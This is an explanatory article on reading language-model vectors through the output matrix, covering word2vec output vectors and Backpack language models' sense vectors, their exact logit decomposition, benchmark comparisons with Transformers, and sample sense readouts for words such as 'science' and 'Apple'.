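# Context-free vocabulary readouts: reading what a language model has learned from its word components

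## How a vector is read as a list of words

A context-free vocabulary readout is a way to inspect a language model's stored weights without running the model on text. A language model holds learned vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) for the words in its vocabulary, and its last step multiplies a vector by a matrix to get a score for every word that could come next. A stored vector can be put straight into that last step to see which words score highest. Under the right conditions, the resulting list shows exactly what the vector adds to a prediction. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model whose design guarantees those conditions. Most other language models meet them only partly.

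### From text to scores

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPT-2 vocabulary, which Hewitt and colleagues used, has 50,257 tokens. Because some tokens are only pieces, a readout for "science" can list the fragment "reprodu" alongside "replication".

The model begins by looking up each token of the text in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. That row is the token's embedding. In a Transformer, the standard design for large language models, a stack of layers then combines information across the text and computes a hidden state at each position, a vector that depends on the context. The last hidden state meets the output matrix, which also holds one vector per token, the token's output vector. The dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is the token's logit, its raw score. Finally a function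 called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one.

The same arithmetic works for any vector of the right length, not just a hidden state, and the resulting list of scores is the vector's readout. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this operation vocabulary projection and calls the output matrix the unembedding matrix.

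Some models use weight tying, meaning that a single matrix serves for both input and output, so a token's embedding and its output vector are the same. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the Qwen3 family ties the matrices in its smaller models and separates them in its larger ones, while OLMo 2 and 3 separate them at every size. In an untied OLMo model with a billion parameters, the average cosine between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even the best linear map from one set to the other raised it only to 0.574. The embeddings and output vectors of such a model therefore use largely different coordinate systems, which makes it hard to read the embeddings with the output matrix.

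### What "linear" and "non-contextual" each contribute

Multiplication by a matrix is linear: the readout of a sum is the sum of the readouts, and doubling a vector doubles its readout. So if a model builds its final vector as a weighted sum,

$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$$

then the logits are $a_1$ times the readout of $v_1$, plus $a_2$ times the readout of $v_2$, and so on. Each part can be read separately and the readings add up to the whole. This works for logits and fails for probabilities, because softmax is not linear. What a part does to the probabilities is multiply the odds between tokens, which is why papers call such contributions log-linear.

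A non-linear step between the sum and the output matrix prevents us from calculating each part's contribution separately. GPT-2 has such a step, a normalisation that divides the whole vector by its standard deviation. How much one part contributes therefore depends on how large the other parts are.

"Non-contextual" means that a vector depends only on the token or the weights and never on the surrounding text, so a single readout covers every sentence in which the token appears. This property is separate from linearity, and a vector can have either one alone. The last vector a Transformer computes goes through the output matrix linearly, but it depends on the surrounding text, so its readout describes only one position in one text. An embedding in GPT-2 is non-contextual, but many non-linear layers stand between it and the logits. Multiplying it by the output matrix still gives a list of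 words, but that list is not guaranteed to show what the model will do with the token.

Other common tools start from hidden states, so they need text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as part of speech, from a model's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

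### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and each vector has two entries. The output vectors are (0, 2) for "river", (2, 0) for "loan" and (1, 1) for "the". The model has learned two vectors for "bank", (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). In a Backpack, such vectors are called sense vectors.

The first sense vector gives "loan" a score of 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 3. "River" gets 0 × 1.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and "the" gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The second sense vector swaps the scores of "loan" and "river".

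| Token | Output vector | Readout of (1.5, −0.5) | Readout of (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.8 of the first plus 0.2 of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 2) | −1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| loan | (2, 0) | 3 | −1 | 2.2 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are calculated, but a person chooses the labels "money" and "water" for the two vectors after reading the lists, and those labels could be wrong.

The last column shows that the readout is linear. If a context leads the model to weight the first sense vector by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, the summed vector is (1.1, −0.1), and reading it directly gives the same scores as mixing the two readouts in the same proportions. The first sense vector at full weight multiplies the odds of "loan" against "river" by $e^4$, about 55, while the mixture multiplies them by $e^{2.4}$, about 11.

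### How to read the list

Scores in a readout are relative. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. A negative score therefore does not by itself mean that a vector lowers a token's probability, and a score of 1 can correspond to different probabilities. For example, "the" scores 1 in both readouts of "bank". Softmax gives it about 12% of the probability in the first readout. In an equal mix of the two sense vectors, "the" still scores 1, but so do the other two tokens, so it gets a third.

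One remedy is to subtract the average score from each score. The first readout becomes −2 for "river", 2 for "loan" and 0 for "the", which shows that the vector lowers "river" as much as it raises "loan".

A ranking also discards the vector's size. The vector (0.015, −0.005) ranks the three tokens exactly as (1.5, −0.5) does, but on its own it gives them probabilities of 33%, 34% and 33%, which is almost no preference. Very short vectors can also mislead when the readout includes a model's final normalisation. *Backward Lens* (2024) reports that vectors close to zero produce lists resembling the one for the zero vector. In a purely linear readout the zero vector has no list, since every token scores 0. But GPT-2's normalisation adds a learned bias that has its own readout, and the lists for near-zero vectors presumably show mostly that. *Backward Lens* recommends rescaling such vectors before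 projecting them.

The length of the output vectors matters too. A dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors times both their lengths, so a token with a long output vector gets a large score from any vector that points even roughly its way. Stretch "the" in the example from (1, 1) to (4, 4) and it scores 4 on both sense vectors, ahead of "loan" on one and "river" on the other. Those scores are correct, and such a model really would favour "the" after "bank". They are a poor guide to what is special about "bank", though, because "the" would head the list for a great many other vectors as well. (For a vector pointing the opposite way, a long output vector lands the token at the very bottom.)

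The evidence is mixed on whether the long vectors always belong to common words, which a reader could learn to skip. Lopardo and colleagues plotted length against frequency for OLMo-1B early in training. They found that output vectors grow longer as tokens become more frequent, up to around 10,000 occurrences in their sample of English, and then shorter again for the most frequent tokens. In GPT-2 small, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found many of the longest output vectors among rare tokens, including "glitch tokens", strings so scarce in the training text that the model barely learned them. To correct for length, that paper subtracts the average output vector from all of them and then scales each to the same length. The subtraction shifts every logit by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The scaling does change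 the scores relative to each other, so the tokens are no longer ranked by logit. Which version to prefer depends on whether the reader wants to know what the model will predict or what the vector is about.

Frequency also affects readouts in another way. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that output vectors encode the logarithm of each token's average probability along a shared direction, and that moving the vectors along this direction changes those average probabilities. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) split the output matrix into its singular directions, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches them. Removing the axes at both ends of this ordering shifted the logits of frequent tokens far more than removing those in the middle, and rare tokens were much less sensitive.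 A vector with a strong component along one of these frequency-related directions will have common words at one end of its list, whatever else it encodes.

Papers usually print only the top five or ten tokens, and five is about one in ten thousand of the 50,257 in the vocabulary. Such a list can look decisive even when its tokens hold little of the probability. If five tokens score 8 and all the others score 0, softmax gives the five only 23% of the probability between them, because the small shares of the other fifty thousand add up. A top-five list also leaves out the tokens the vector suppresses. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, follow a more careful routine with vectors from inside ordinary Transformers. They centre the vector, project it, and keep the sixteen highest and the sixteen lowest tokens. They also check how frequent the listed tokens are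 in the corpus, and repeat the projection with the one, four or eight leading singular directions removed.

### An early case: word2vec

The idea is older than the Transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), introduced two small models for learning word vectors, which became known through the word2vec software. One of them, the continuous bag-of-words model, predicts a missing word from its neighbours. Their best configuration used the four words before it and the four after. The model averages the neighbours' vectors and scores the vocabulary against the average. It is called a "bag" because it ignores word order. To save computation, they had removed the non-linear hidden layer of earlier neural language models, and this also left a model that a readout can describe completely.

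Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, wrote out the algebra. Every word $w$ has an input vector $v_w$, for when it appears as context, and an output vector $v'_w$, for when it is a candidate answer. With $C$ context words,

$$h = \frac{1}{C}\,(v_{w_1} + \dots + v_{w_C}), \qquad z_j = v'_j \cdot h$$

and softmax does the rest. Each context word contributes exactly $1/C$ of its own readout, in every sentence it occurs in.

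Rong's derivation also explains why the readouts are meaningful. After each training example, the output vector of word $j$ changes by $-\eta\, e_j\, h$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, $h$ is the context average, and $e_j$ is the prediction error, which is the probability the model gave the word, minus 1 if the word was the right answer. The right answer's output vector therefore moves towards the context average, and the output vectors of words that were given too much probability move away from it. Over millions of examples, words that keep appearing near "bank" end up with output vectors that have a large dot product with the input vector of "bank", and these dot products are the numbers shown in a readout.

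The original 2013 model did not quite allow this readout. To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary at every step, it used hierarchical softmax, which arranges the words as the leaves of a binary tree. Rong points out that this method gives output vectors to the tree's branching points instead of to the words. A second paper from the same year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, offered negative sampling as an alternative, which trains the model to score the true word above a handful of randomly drawn ones. The readout still works with negative sampling because each word keeps its own output vector.

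Few people looked at word2vec's output matrix, because the software deletes it by default when training ends. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016) kept it in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*. They trained a bag-of-words model on about 619 million Bing search queries and compared the input vector of "yale" with both sets of vectors. Its nearest neighbours among the input vectors, after "yale" itself, were harvard, nyu, cornell, tulane and tufts. Its nearest neighbours among the output vectors were faculty, alumni, orientation, haven and graduate. They ranked by cosine rather than raw logits, partly because the length of a word2vec vector tracks the word's frequency. Comparing input vectors finds words of the same kind, while a readout finds words that tend to occur near the original word, so someone who expects synonyms will misread it.

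The bag-of-words model has only one input vector per word. In the toy vocabulary, no single vector for "bank" can give both "river" and "loan" a higher logit than "the", because the output vector of "the" lies exactly halfway between theirs and its logit is always the average of their logits. If training settled on the midpoint of the two sense vectors, (0.5, 0.5), every word in the readout would have the same logit. The context couldn't reduce the weight on one use of "bank" either, since every word in the window gets the same weight. Hewitt and colleagues show that the continuous bag-of-words model is a Backpack with one sense vector per word and uniform weights. Their own model gives each token several sense vectors and computes the weights from the whole context.

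## The Backpack language model and its exact readout

A Backpack divides prediction between two networks. The first maps each token to a fixed set of sense vectors, regardless of the surrounding text. The second takes the text as input and produces only a set of weights for those vectors. The model adds up the weighted sense vectors and multiplies the sum by the output matrix, with no non-linear step in between. Hewitt and colleagues chose the name because a backpack is like a bag but more orderly. The sense vectors don't depend on word order, as in a bag of words, but their weights do.

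### How the model makes a prediction

The largest model in the 2023 paper has 16 sense vectors per token, each a list of 768 numbers. A table holding all of them would need 50,257 × 16 × 768 entries, about 618 million, which is several times the size of the whole model. Hewitt and colleagues compute the vectors instead. A feed-forward network (layers of matrix multiplication with a simple non-linear function between them) takes a token's embedding of 768 numbers and returns 12,288 numbers, which the model cuts into 16 vectors:

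$$C(x) = \mathrm{FF}(Ex)$$

Here $x$ is a token, $Ex$ is its embedding, and $C(x)_\ell$ is its $\ell$-th sense vector. Every token goes through the same network, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may be why a given sense number tends to play a similar role across many words. The network includes normalisation steps like the one that complicates GPT-2's readout, but they don't complicate this one, because each acts on a single token's numbers before any summing. After training, anyone can run the network once for each token and store the results, so the sense vectors are as fixed as those of word2vec.

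The weights come from an ordinary Transformer with 124 million parameters (learned numbers), the size of GPT-2 small. In a normal language model its last hidden state would go to the output matrix, but in a Backpack the hidden states serve only to compute the weights. For each sense number $\ell$, the model multiplies the hidden state at the current position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a short vector called a query, $q^\ell_i$. It multiplies the hidden state at each position $j$ by another learned matrix to get a key, $k^\ell_j$. The dot product of query and key measures how well they match, and a softmax over positions turns the matches into weights:

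$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = \frac{e^{\,q^\ell_i \cdot k^\ell_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q^\ell_i \cdot k^\ell_m}}$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because the model must not use the words it predicts as input. Transformers use the same calculation, called attention, inside their layers.

Exponentials are positive, so no sense weight can be negative. At every position, the division makes the weights for each of the 16 sense numbers add up to one over the tokens so far, not over the senses of a single token. When the text has only one token, all 16 of its senses therefore get a weight of exactly 1, and the prediction comes from their plain sum. In a longer text, the model can reduce the weight on sense 3 of "bank" only by moving it to sense 3 of other tokens.

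The model then forms the weighted sum and scores the vocabulary against it:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad z = E^{\top} o_i$$

Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token, at position $i+1$. One equation in the 2023 paper is imprecise about this index, but *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) writes it out clearly. The matrix $E$ also supplies the embeddings, so the model ties its weights. The code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained models, confirms the tying and shows that the output layer has no bias, so the model adds no constant to the logits.

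### Why the readout is exact

Take any token $w$ in the vocabulary and call its output vector $e_w$. Because the output matrix acts linearly, the logit of $w$ splits into one term per sense vector:

$$z_w = e_w \cdot o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, \big(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

The term in brackets is the score of $w$ in the readout of sense $\ell$ of token $x_j$. It does not depend on any hidden state or position, so it is the same in every text that contains $x_j$. Context enters only through the weight $\alpha_{\ell ij}$. Each sense adds its readout times this weight to the logits, which is what Hewitt and colleagues mean when they call the readout exact up to a scalar.

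Because the weight cannot be negative, the context can scale a sense's word scores up or down but cannot reverse their order. If a sense scores "loan" above "river", it will not favour "river" over "loan" in any text, although other senses may outweigh it.

In the toy vocabulary from the previous section, the first sense of "bank" scores "river" −1, "loan" 3 and "the" 1, and the second swaps the scores of "river" and "loan". Suppose that the Transformer gives these senses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in a text about mortgages. These two weights add up to one only by coincidence. Each sense's weights sum to one across "bank" and the earlier tokens, so the first senses of the earlier tokens share the remaining 0.2, and their second senses share the remaining 0.8. For simplicity, assume that all those other vectors are zero.

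| Token | Weights 0.8 and 0.2: logit | Probability | Weights 0.2 and 0.8: logit | Probability | First sense removed from the 0.8 and 0.2 case: logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | −0.2 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| loan | 2.2 | 0.72 | −0.2 | 0.07 | −0.2 | 0.21 |
| the | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

With the first pair of weights "loan" has a probability of 0.72. Swap the weights, as the Transformer might in a text about fishing, and "river" has 0.72 instead, though no vector has changed. The single-vector model of the previous section could not do this. (A Backpack with this output matrix still cannot put both words above "the" at the same position, but it can put whichever one the context calls for on top.)

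The last two columns show the effect of deleting only the first sense of "bank". The logit of "loan" falls from 2.2 to −0.2, a drop of exactly 2.4, which is the sense's weight of 0.8 times its score of 3. In the fishing text, where the same sense has a weight of 0.2, deleting it lowers the logit by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Both drops can be calculated from the readout and the weight without running the model again. The drop in probability is not proportional to the weight. The probability of "loan" falls by about 51 percentage points after the first deletion and about 3 after the second.

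The trained model behaves as the algebra predicts. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) added up the separate contributions in the model that Hewitt and colleagues released and compared the totals with the model's own logits. The relative difference was 4 in 10 million, the size of a rounding error, and they found no negative weights. They also trained a smaller Backpack of the original kind. At 300 positions in held-out text, they removed the ten largest contributions to the target token's logit, one at a time, and each removal changed the logit by the predicted amount to about one part in a million. They then trained a version with a small non-linear network after the sum. It still had sense vectors and weights, but the median error in the contributions was 48%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes fell from 1 to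 0.77.

Sense weights also differ from the attention weights inside a Transformer, whose value as explanations researchers have long debated. An attention weight multiplies a vector that later layers transform, so a large weight need not matter much to the output. A sense weight multiplies a fixed vector that contributes directly to the logits. How much a sense contributes to a particular word's logit is its weight times its score for that word. A sense with a weight of 0.9 and a score of 0.1 for "loan" therefore contributes 0.09, less than the 0.3 from a sense with a weight of 0.1 and a score of 3.

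### Training results

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks at three sizes on OpenWebText, a public approximation of the web pages used to train GPT-2. Each model trained on 52 billion tokens, about five passes over the data. For comparison, they trained three ordinary Transformers on the same schedule, each with the same design as the Transformer inside the corresponding Backpack.

They measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, on OpenWebText and on Wikipedia articles. They also used two standard tests, LAMBADA and BLiMP. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires information from far back in it. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the score is how often the model gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

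| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, Micro | 40M | 31.5 | 71.5 | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| Transformer, Micro | 30M | 34.4 | 79.5 | 21.3% | 77.8% |
| Backpack, Mini | 100M | 23.5 | 49.0 | 31.6% | 76.2% |
| Transformer, Mini | 70M | 24.5 | 52.8 | 29.7% | 80.4% |
| Backpack, Small | 170M | 20.1 | 40.9 | 37.5% | 76.3% |
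| Transformer, Small | 124M | 20.2 | 42.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% |

In the main result, the largest Backpack has a perplexity of 20.1 on OpenWebText, against 20.2 for the Transformer it is paired with (first column of scores). This result is weaker than it looks, because the Backpack contains a Transformer of the same size as its rival plus another 46 million parameters, nearly all of them in the sense network. Those extra parameters produced readable sense vectors but almost no improvement in perplexity, and Hewitt and colleagues say openly that the interpretability requires a larger model. When Skianis and colleagues trained both designs with equal parameter counts, the Transformer did clearly better. The Backpack also took about 1.4 times as long to run as its underlying Transformer and needed more training to converge.

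The Backpack also does worse relative to the Transformer as the models grow. Its lead on OpenWebText shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0 to 0.1, while its deficit on BLiMP widens from 2.2 points to 4.2 to 5.6. From the smallest size to the largest, the Transformers gain about four points of grammatical accuracy and the Backpacks gain less than one. Hewitt and colleagues call the split between LAMBADA and BLiMP curious and do not explain it. They compared only three sizes and could train only one Small model of each kind, so some of this may be chance. They list the behaviour of larger Backpacks as a fundamental uncertainty.

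In a separate experiment, Hewitt and colleagues varied the number of sense vectors per token, using the middle model size and half the training steps. Perplexity was 38.6, 29.3, 26.0 and 24.1 with 1, 4, 16 and 64 senses. (The paper's table lists 38.5 for 1 sense and 24.0 for 64.) Model size can't explain the improvement from 1 sense to 4, since the change added only 1.3 million parameters to a model of about 75 million. Going from 16 senses to 64 added almost 20 million parameters and improved perplexity much less.

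The experiment changes both the number of vectors per word and the number of ways the model can weight the text, though. Each sense number has its own set of weights, so a model with 64 senses has 64 sets at each position, while a model with one sense has only one. A one-sense Backpack therefore lacks alternative vectors for "bank", and it also can't draw on one aspect of the nearest word and a different aspect of a word ten places back. The perplexities don't show how much each limitation worsens prediction, but they do imply that the senses of a trained model are not copies of one another. Hewitt and colleagues point out that linearly dependent sense vectors (ones that the model could build out of the others) would amount to having fewer senses, and models with fewer senses predict worse.

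### What a sense promotes and when the model uses it

The readout of a sense lists the words that the sense promotes. How much the model uses that sense in a given text depends on weights computed by a 124-million-parameter Transformer, which contains nearly three quarters of the Small Backpack's parameters and is as hard to understand as any other Transformer. Once the model has processed a text, anyone can look up the weights and see how all the contributions add up. Before that, the readout gives the direction of a sense's effect but not its size. It never explains why a sense gets a particular weight.

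*Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford student project by Chen and Kim that Hewitt mentored, separated the two parts experimentally. Chen and Kim took pairs of sentences that differ only in number, such as "the author laughs" and "the authors laugh". They computed the sense weights on one sentence and applied them to the sense vectors of the other, which left the second sentence's words, and therefore all their readouts, unchanged.

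The effect depended on the construction. In sentences with two joined verbs ("the author laughs and smiles"), weights from the plural sentence made the model prefer a plural second verb after a singular subject in all 20 cases. Weights from the singular sentence had the opposite effect in 13 of 20. In sentences with a single verb directly after the subject, the counts were 7 and 1 out of 20. With reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves", they were 14 and 1 out of 140. Chen and Kim note that the model tends to prefer plural verbs anyway, which may account for some of the imbalance. But in the joined-verb sentences, the verb form the model prefers depends heavily on the weights, and a list of promoted words would not show this dependence.

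Chen and Kim then traced where the choice of verb form came from. In the formula for the logits, each sense of each token contributes its weight times its readout entry for the word being scored. For each sense, they subtracted the contribution to the wrong verb form from the contribution to the right one. In "the authors laugh and smile", "authors" requires a plural verb. Yet the sense vectors of "authors" contributed little to the choice between "smile" and "smiles". The largest contributions came from "the", which appears in both the singular and plural versions of the sentence.

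Most of that came from sense 5 of "the". Its readout has "were", "have" and "remain" near the bottom, so giving it more weight makes plural verbs less likely. The weights for singular and plural sentences of this type were similar overall and differed mainly on this sense. When Chen and Kim increased its weight by hand, the model shifted to singular verbs, and when they reduced it, the model shifted to plural ones. Presumably the Transformer detects whether the noun is plural and adjusts the weight on "the" accordingly.

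Reading only the sense vectors would correctly show that one sense of "the" suppresses plural verbs, but not that the noun sets how strongly it does so. A reader might conclude from the readouts of "authors" that the noun has little to do with agreement. Chen and Kim make the same point about their own scores. A score shows which sense vector a contribution passed through, but identifying the token responsible would require analyzing the Transformer that sets the weights.

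### Negation

Hewitt and colleagues often heard the objection that adding up fixed vectors can't be enough for language, usually with negation as the example. After "the film was not good", the sum still seems to contain whatever "good" promotes, and adding something for "not" doesn't remove it. The objection is sound against a model with fixed weights, such as word2vec's bag of words, because "not" would add the same scores in every sentence, whatever word followed it.

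They reply that a Backpack's weights are not fixed. A Transformer that recognises the negation can move weight from the senses of "good" that promote praise to more suitable senses. In the toy example, the same kind of shift, from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, lowers the probability of "loan" from 0.72 to 0.07 without changing any vector.

Hewitt and colleagues note that this reply holds only if the necessary building blocks exist in the text so far. If "bank" had only its first sense, and the other tokens contributed nothing, "river" would score minus the weight and "the" would score plus the weight. No permitted weight would put "river" ahead, and the best possible result would be a tie at zero. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) raise a more general concern in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of models designed to be readable. Sums of fixed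 sense vectors, they say, may limit what a model can express when senses interact in non-linear ways. Simple addition is a good test case, because the right answer after "two plus three is" depends on both numbers jointly. No fixed list for "two" or for "three" can single out "five" in every sum, so the model has to reach the answer through its choice of weights.

Skianis and colleagues add that a weight can be zero but not negative. The model can ignore the water sense of "bank", but it cannot subtract that sense to lower the score for "river". The output is the sum of 16 weighted averages, one for each sense number. Each is an average of the vectors available in the text for that sense number, so it lies between them (in mathematical terms, in their convex hull). In the toy example, the vector (2, −1) would favour "loan" even more strongly than the first sense does, with scores of 4 for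 "loan" and −2 for "river". Reaching it would take 1.25 times the first sense minus 0.25 times the second, but a Backpack's weights cannot be above 1 or below 0.

### The arbitrary-basis problem

Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers, but they describe one way Backpacks might be. In a space of 768 dimensions, any 768 linearly independent vectors form a basis, so some combination of them gives any vector. Each token brings 16 sense vectors, so 48 different tokens could be enough to form a basis. A sufficiently powerful Transformer could then compute the prediction internally, as Transformers normally do, and output the weights that reproduce it, so what the individual sense vectors promote would hardly matter.

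They offer this as a point in favour of the model's predictive power, but it counts against the readout. Every readout in such a model would still be exact, but a person reading the sense vectors would learn very little, because everything that distinguished one prediction from another would be in the weights.

The limits on the weights rule out the simplest version of this, because a basis can produce every vector only if the coefficients can be any numbers, including negative ones. The two senses of "bank" form a basis of the plane but can't produce (2, −1). This protection may weaken as the number of senses grows. Skianis and colleagues trained small Backpacks on an artificial task with six tokens, each with its own direction. After two tokens, the model had to output 1.5 times the first token's direction minus 0.5 times the second's, which no weighted average of the two directions can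 equal. The squared error was 0.275 with one or two senses per token, but fell to 0.092 with four, 0.028 with eight and 0.002 with sixteen.

The models with more senses managed this by making senses cancel. Skianis and colleagues describe how this could work with two senses, although their trained two-sense model did not learn to do it. One sense of each token stores 1.5 times the token's direction, and the other stores −0.5 times that direction. The model puts the first sense's weight on the first token and the second sense's weight on the second token, which produces a subtraction without a negative weight. With sixteen senses, the number in the 2023 model, the limit had almost no effect on this task.

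If a trained language model did the same, its readouts would be hard to interpret. The second sense's readout would be the first's with the signs reversed and a third of the magnitude, so anyone who saw it alone would conclude that the word suppresses its own associations. Chen and Kim noticed that senses of the Small Backpack can push the same word's score in opposite directions, but left how they cancel for later work.

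Backpacks may also have too few vectors to produce all the outputs they need. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) converted a trained Transformer into a Backpack, and its predictions became much worse. They attribute this to the small number of senses, which could not span the space of the Transformer's hidden states, but call this "not a formal impossibility result". Their calculation treats the output as a mix of one vector per sense index, whereas the 2023 model can draw on the senses of every token in the text, so the limit is probably looser than their figures suggest.

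Hewitt and colleagues doubt that any architecture is inherently interpretable, and they do not claim that the Backpack is. The equations guarantee how a sense vector affects the logits, but they would hold even if training had filled the sense vectors with meaningless mixtures of words. We have to read the word lists to find out whether it did.

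## What Backpack sense readouts contain in English and Chinese

A Backpack is trained only to predict the next token, so nothing rewards it for learning sense vectors that a person could understand. Many of the resulting word lists are still readable, though some are obscure.

Hewitt and colleagues printed the five highest-scoring tokens for five of the sixteen senses of "science" in their largest model:

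| Sense of "science" | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, fictional, Fiction, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble, reprodu, Discovery |
| 8 | clones, experiments, mage, experiment, rats |
| 9 | religion, rology, hydra, religions, nec |
| 10 | settled, sett, settle, unsett, Sett |

Sense 3 promotes words that often directly follow "science", as in "science fiction" and "science denial". All five tokens for sense 10 are forms or fragments of "settle", probably because web pages often argue about whether the science is settled. Sense 8 has laboratory words and one oddity, "mage". Sense 9 starts with "religion", which writers often contrast with science, but it also includes "hydra" and "nec", which are hard to explain.

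### The same sense number across different words

A sense number often does a similar job for many words. Hewitt and colleagues illustrated this with four of the sixteen numbers:

| Sense number and label | Word | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12, relatedness | tasty | tasty, culinary, tasted, delicious, taste |
| | quickly | quick, quickest, quick, quicker, fast |
| | Apple | Apple, Apple, iPhone, iPhone, iPhones |
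| | believe | belief, Belief, beliefs, believing, believe |
| 3, next word piece | pizza | cutter, tracker, iol, makers, maker |
| | interest | rate, rates, groups, waivers, waiver |
| | the | slightest, same, entirety, rest, latter |
| 14, objects of verbs and modifiers of nouns | build | bridges, wall, lasting, ig, rapport |
| | attest | worthiness, Published, superiority, accuracy, validity |
| | importance | maintaining, wellbeing, teamwork, plurality, upholding |
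| | appreciate | finer, nuance, beauty, irony, simplicity |
| 7, proper-noun associations | Apple | macOS, iCloud, Siri, iOS, tv |
| | Obama | Dreams, Barack, Ob, Michelle, Jeremiah |
| | Messi | Messi, Argentina, Mess, Barcelona, iesta |

(Some words appear twice because the GPT-2 vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.)

"Apple" shows most clearly how the senses differ. Sense 12 lists the company's name and its phone, and sense 7 lists its software. For verbs, sense 14 lists the things they act on, such as "bridges" for "build" or "irony" for "appreciate", and for nouns it lists words that complete them, as in "the importance of maintaining". The sense 3 list for "the" includes "slightest", which is far from the most common word after "the" but rarely follows anything else, so the list seems to favour distinctive followers over frequent ones.

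Hewitt and colleagues came up with the labels and chose which words to print. The two tables cover 19 of the model's roughly 804,000 sense vectors (16 for each of 50,257 tokens). They write that sense 12 seems to encode relatedness for almost all words, but they give no count. They released the model and its sense vectors, so anyone can look up the rest.

Even the published examples don't all fit the labels. Sense 7 of "science" includes the proper nouns "Hubble" and "Discovery", but also "replication" and "citation", which aren't proper nouns. Sense 10 has forms of "settle" for "science" but gendered pronouns for many professions.

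Function words such as "the" and "and" fit the pattern even less well. For these words, Chen and Kim looked at the lowest-scoring tokens instead of the highest. The ten lowest for sense 9 of "and" are all past-tense verbs, including "consulted", "drew", "danced" and "apologised". For sense 9 of "the", they are mostly adjectives and quantity words, such as "few", "better" and "strong". Neither list has much in common with "religion" and "hydra" in sense 9 of "science".

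Chen and Kim also plotted each sense's scores across the whole vocabulary. For content words such as "sports" and "man", the scores formed a bell curve, but several senses of "and" and "the" had a long tail on one side or more than one peak. Fifty words from one grammatical group, such as plural nouns, clustered at a peak or in the tail. Chen and Kim suggest that the odd shapes come from grammatical information. A list of the five highest-scoring words would miss this information, because it concerns whole classes of words and often lies at the low end of the scores.

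### Why a sense number keeps its role

One possible reason, suggested by Hewitt and colleagues, is that all tokens share a feed-forward network. The same part of its final matrix always produces sense 3, so words with similar embeddings get similar sense 3 vectors.

Their other suggestion is that, because each sense number has its own set of weights, the Transformer may learn to use each sense in a similar way whatever the token. Chen and Kim noticed, for example, that the model often puts the weight for sense 3 on the token immediately before the one it is predicting. Training would then adjust sense 3 vectors mostly to predict what comes directly after their token, which matches the label "next word piece".

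Causation could also run the other way. If sense 3 vectors already held likely next words, putting their weight on the latest token would improve the Transformer's predictions. The vectors and the weighting probably develop together. Chen and Kim propose freezing either the sense vectors or the Transformer and training the other from scratch, which could help separate the explanations, but they did not run the experiment.

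The sense numbers have no inherent meaning. The design treats all sixteen senses alike before training, so the random starting values presumably determine which sense takes on which role. Chen and Kim found that gender information, which is in sense 10 of the 16-sense model, was in sense 44 of a Backpack with 64 senses.

Neither explanation accounts for why a person can name the roles. Because of sharing, sense 14 of "build" resembles sense 14 of similar verbs, but this would also happen if the role were an unreadable mixture. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the weighting lets each sense be useful in only some contexts, so a sense can specialise without harming predictions elsewhere. But this doesn't guarantee that the specialised roles match human categories.

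### Uses in prediction, not dictionary senses

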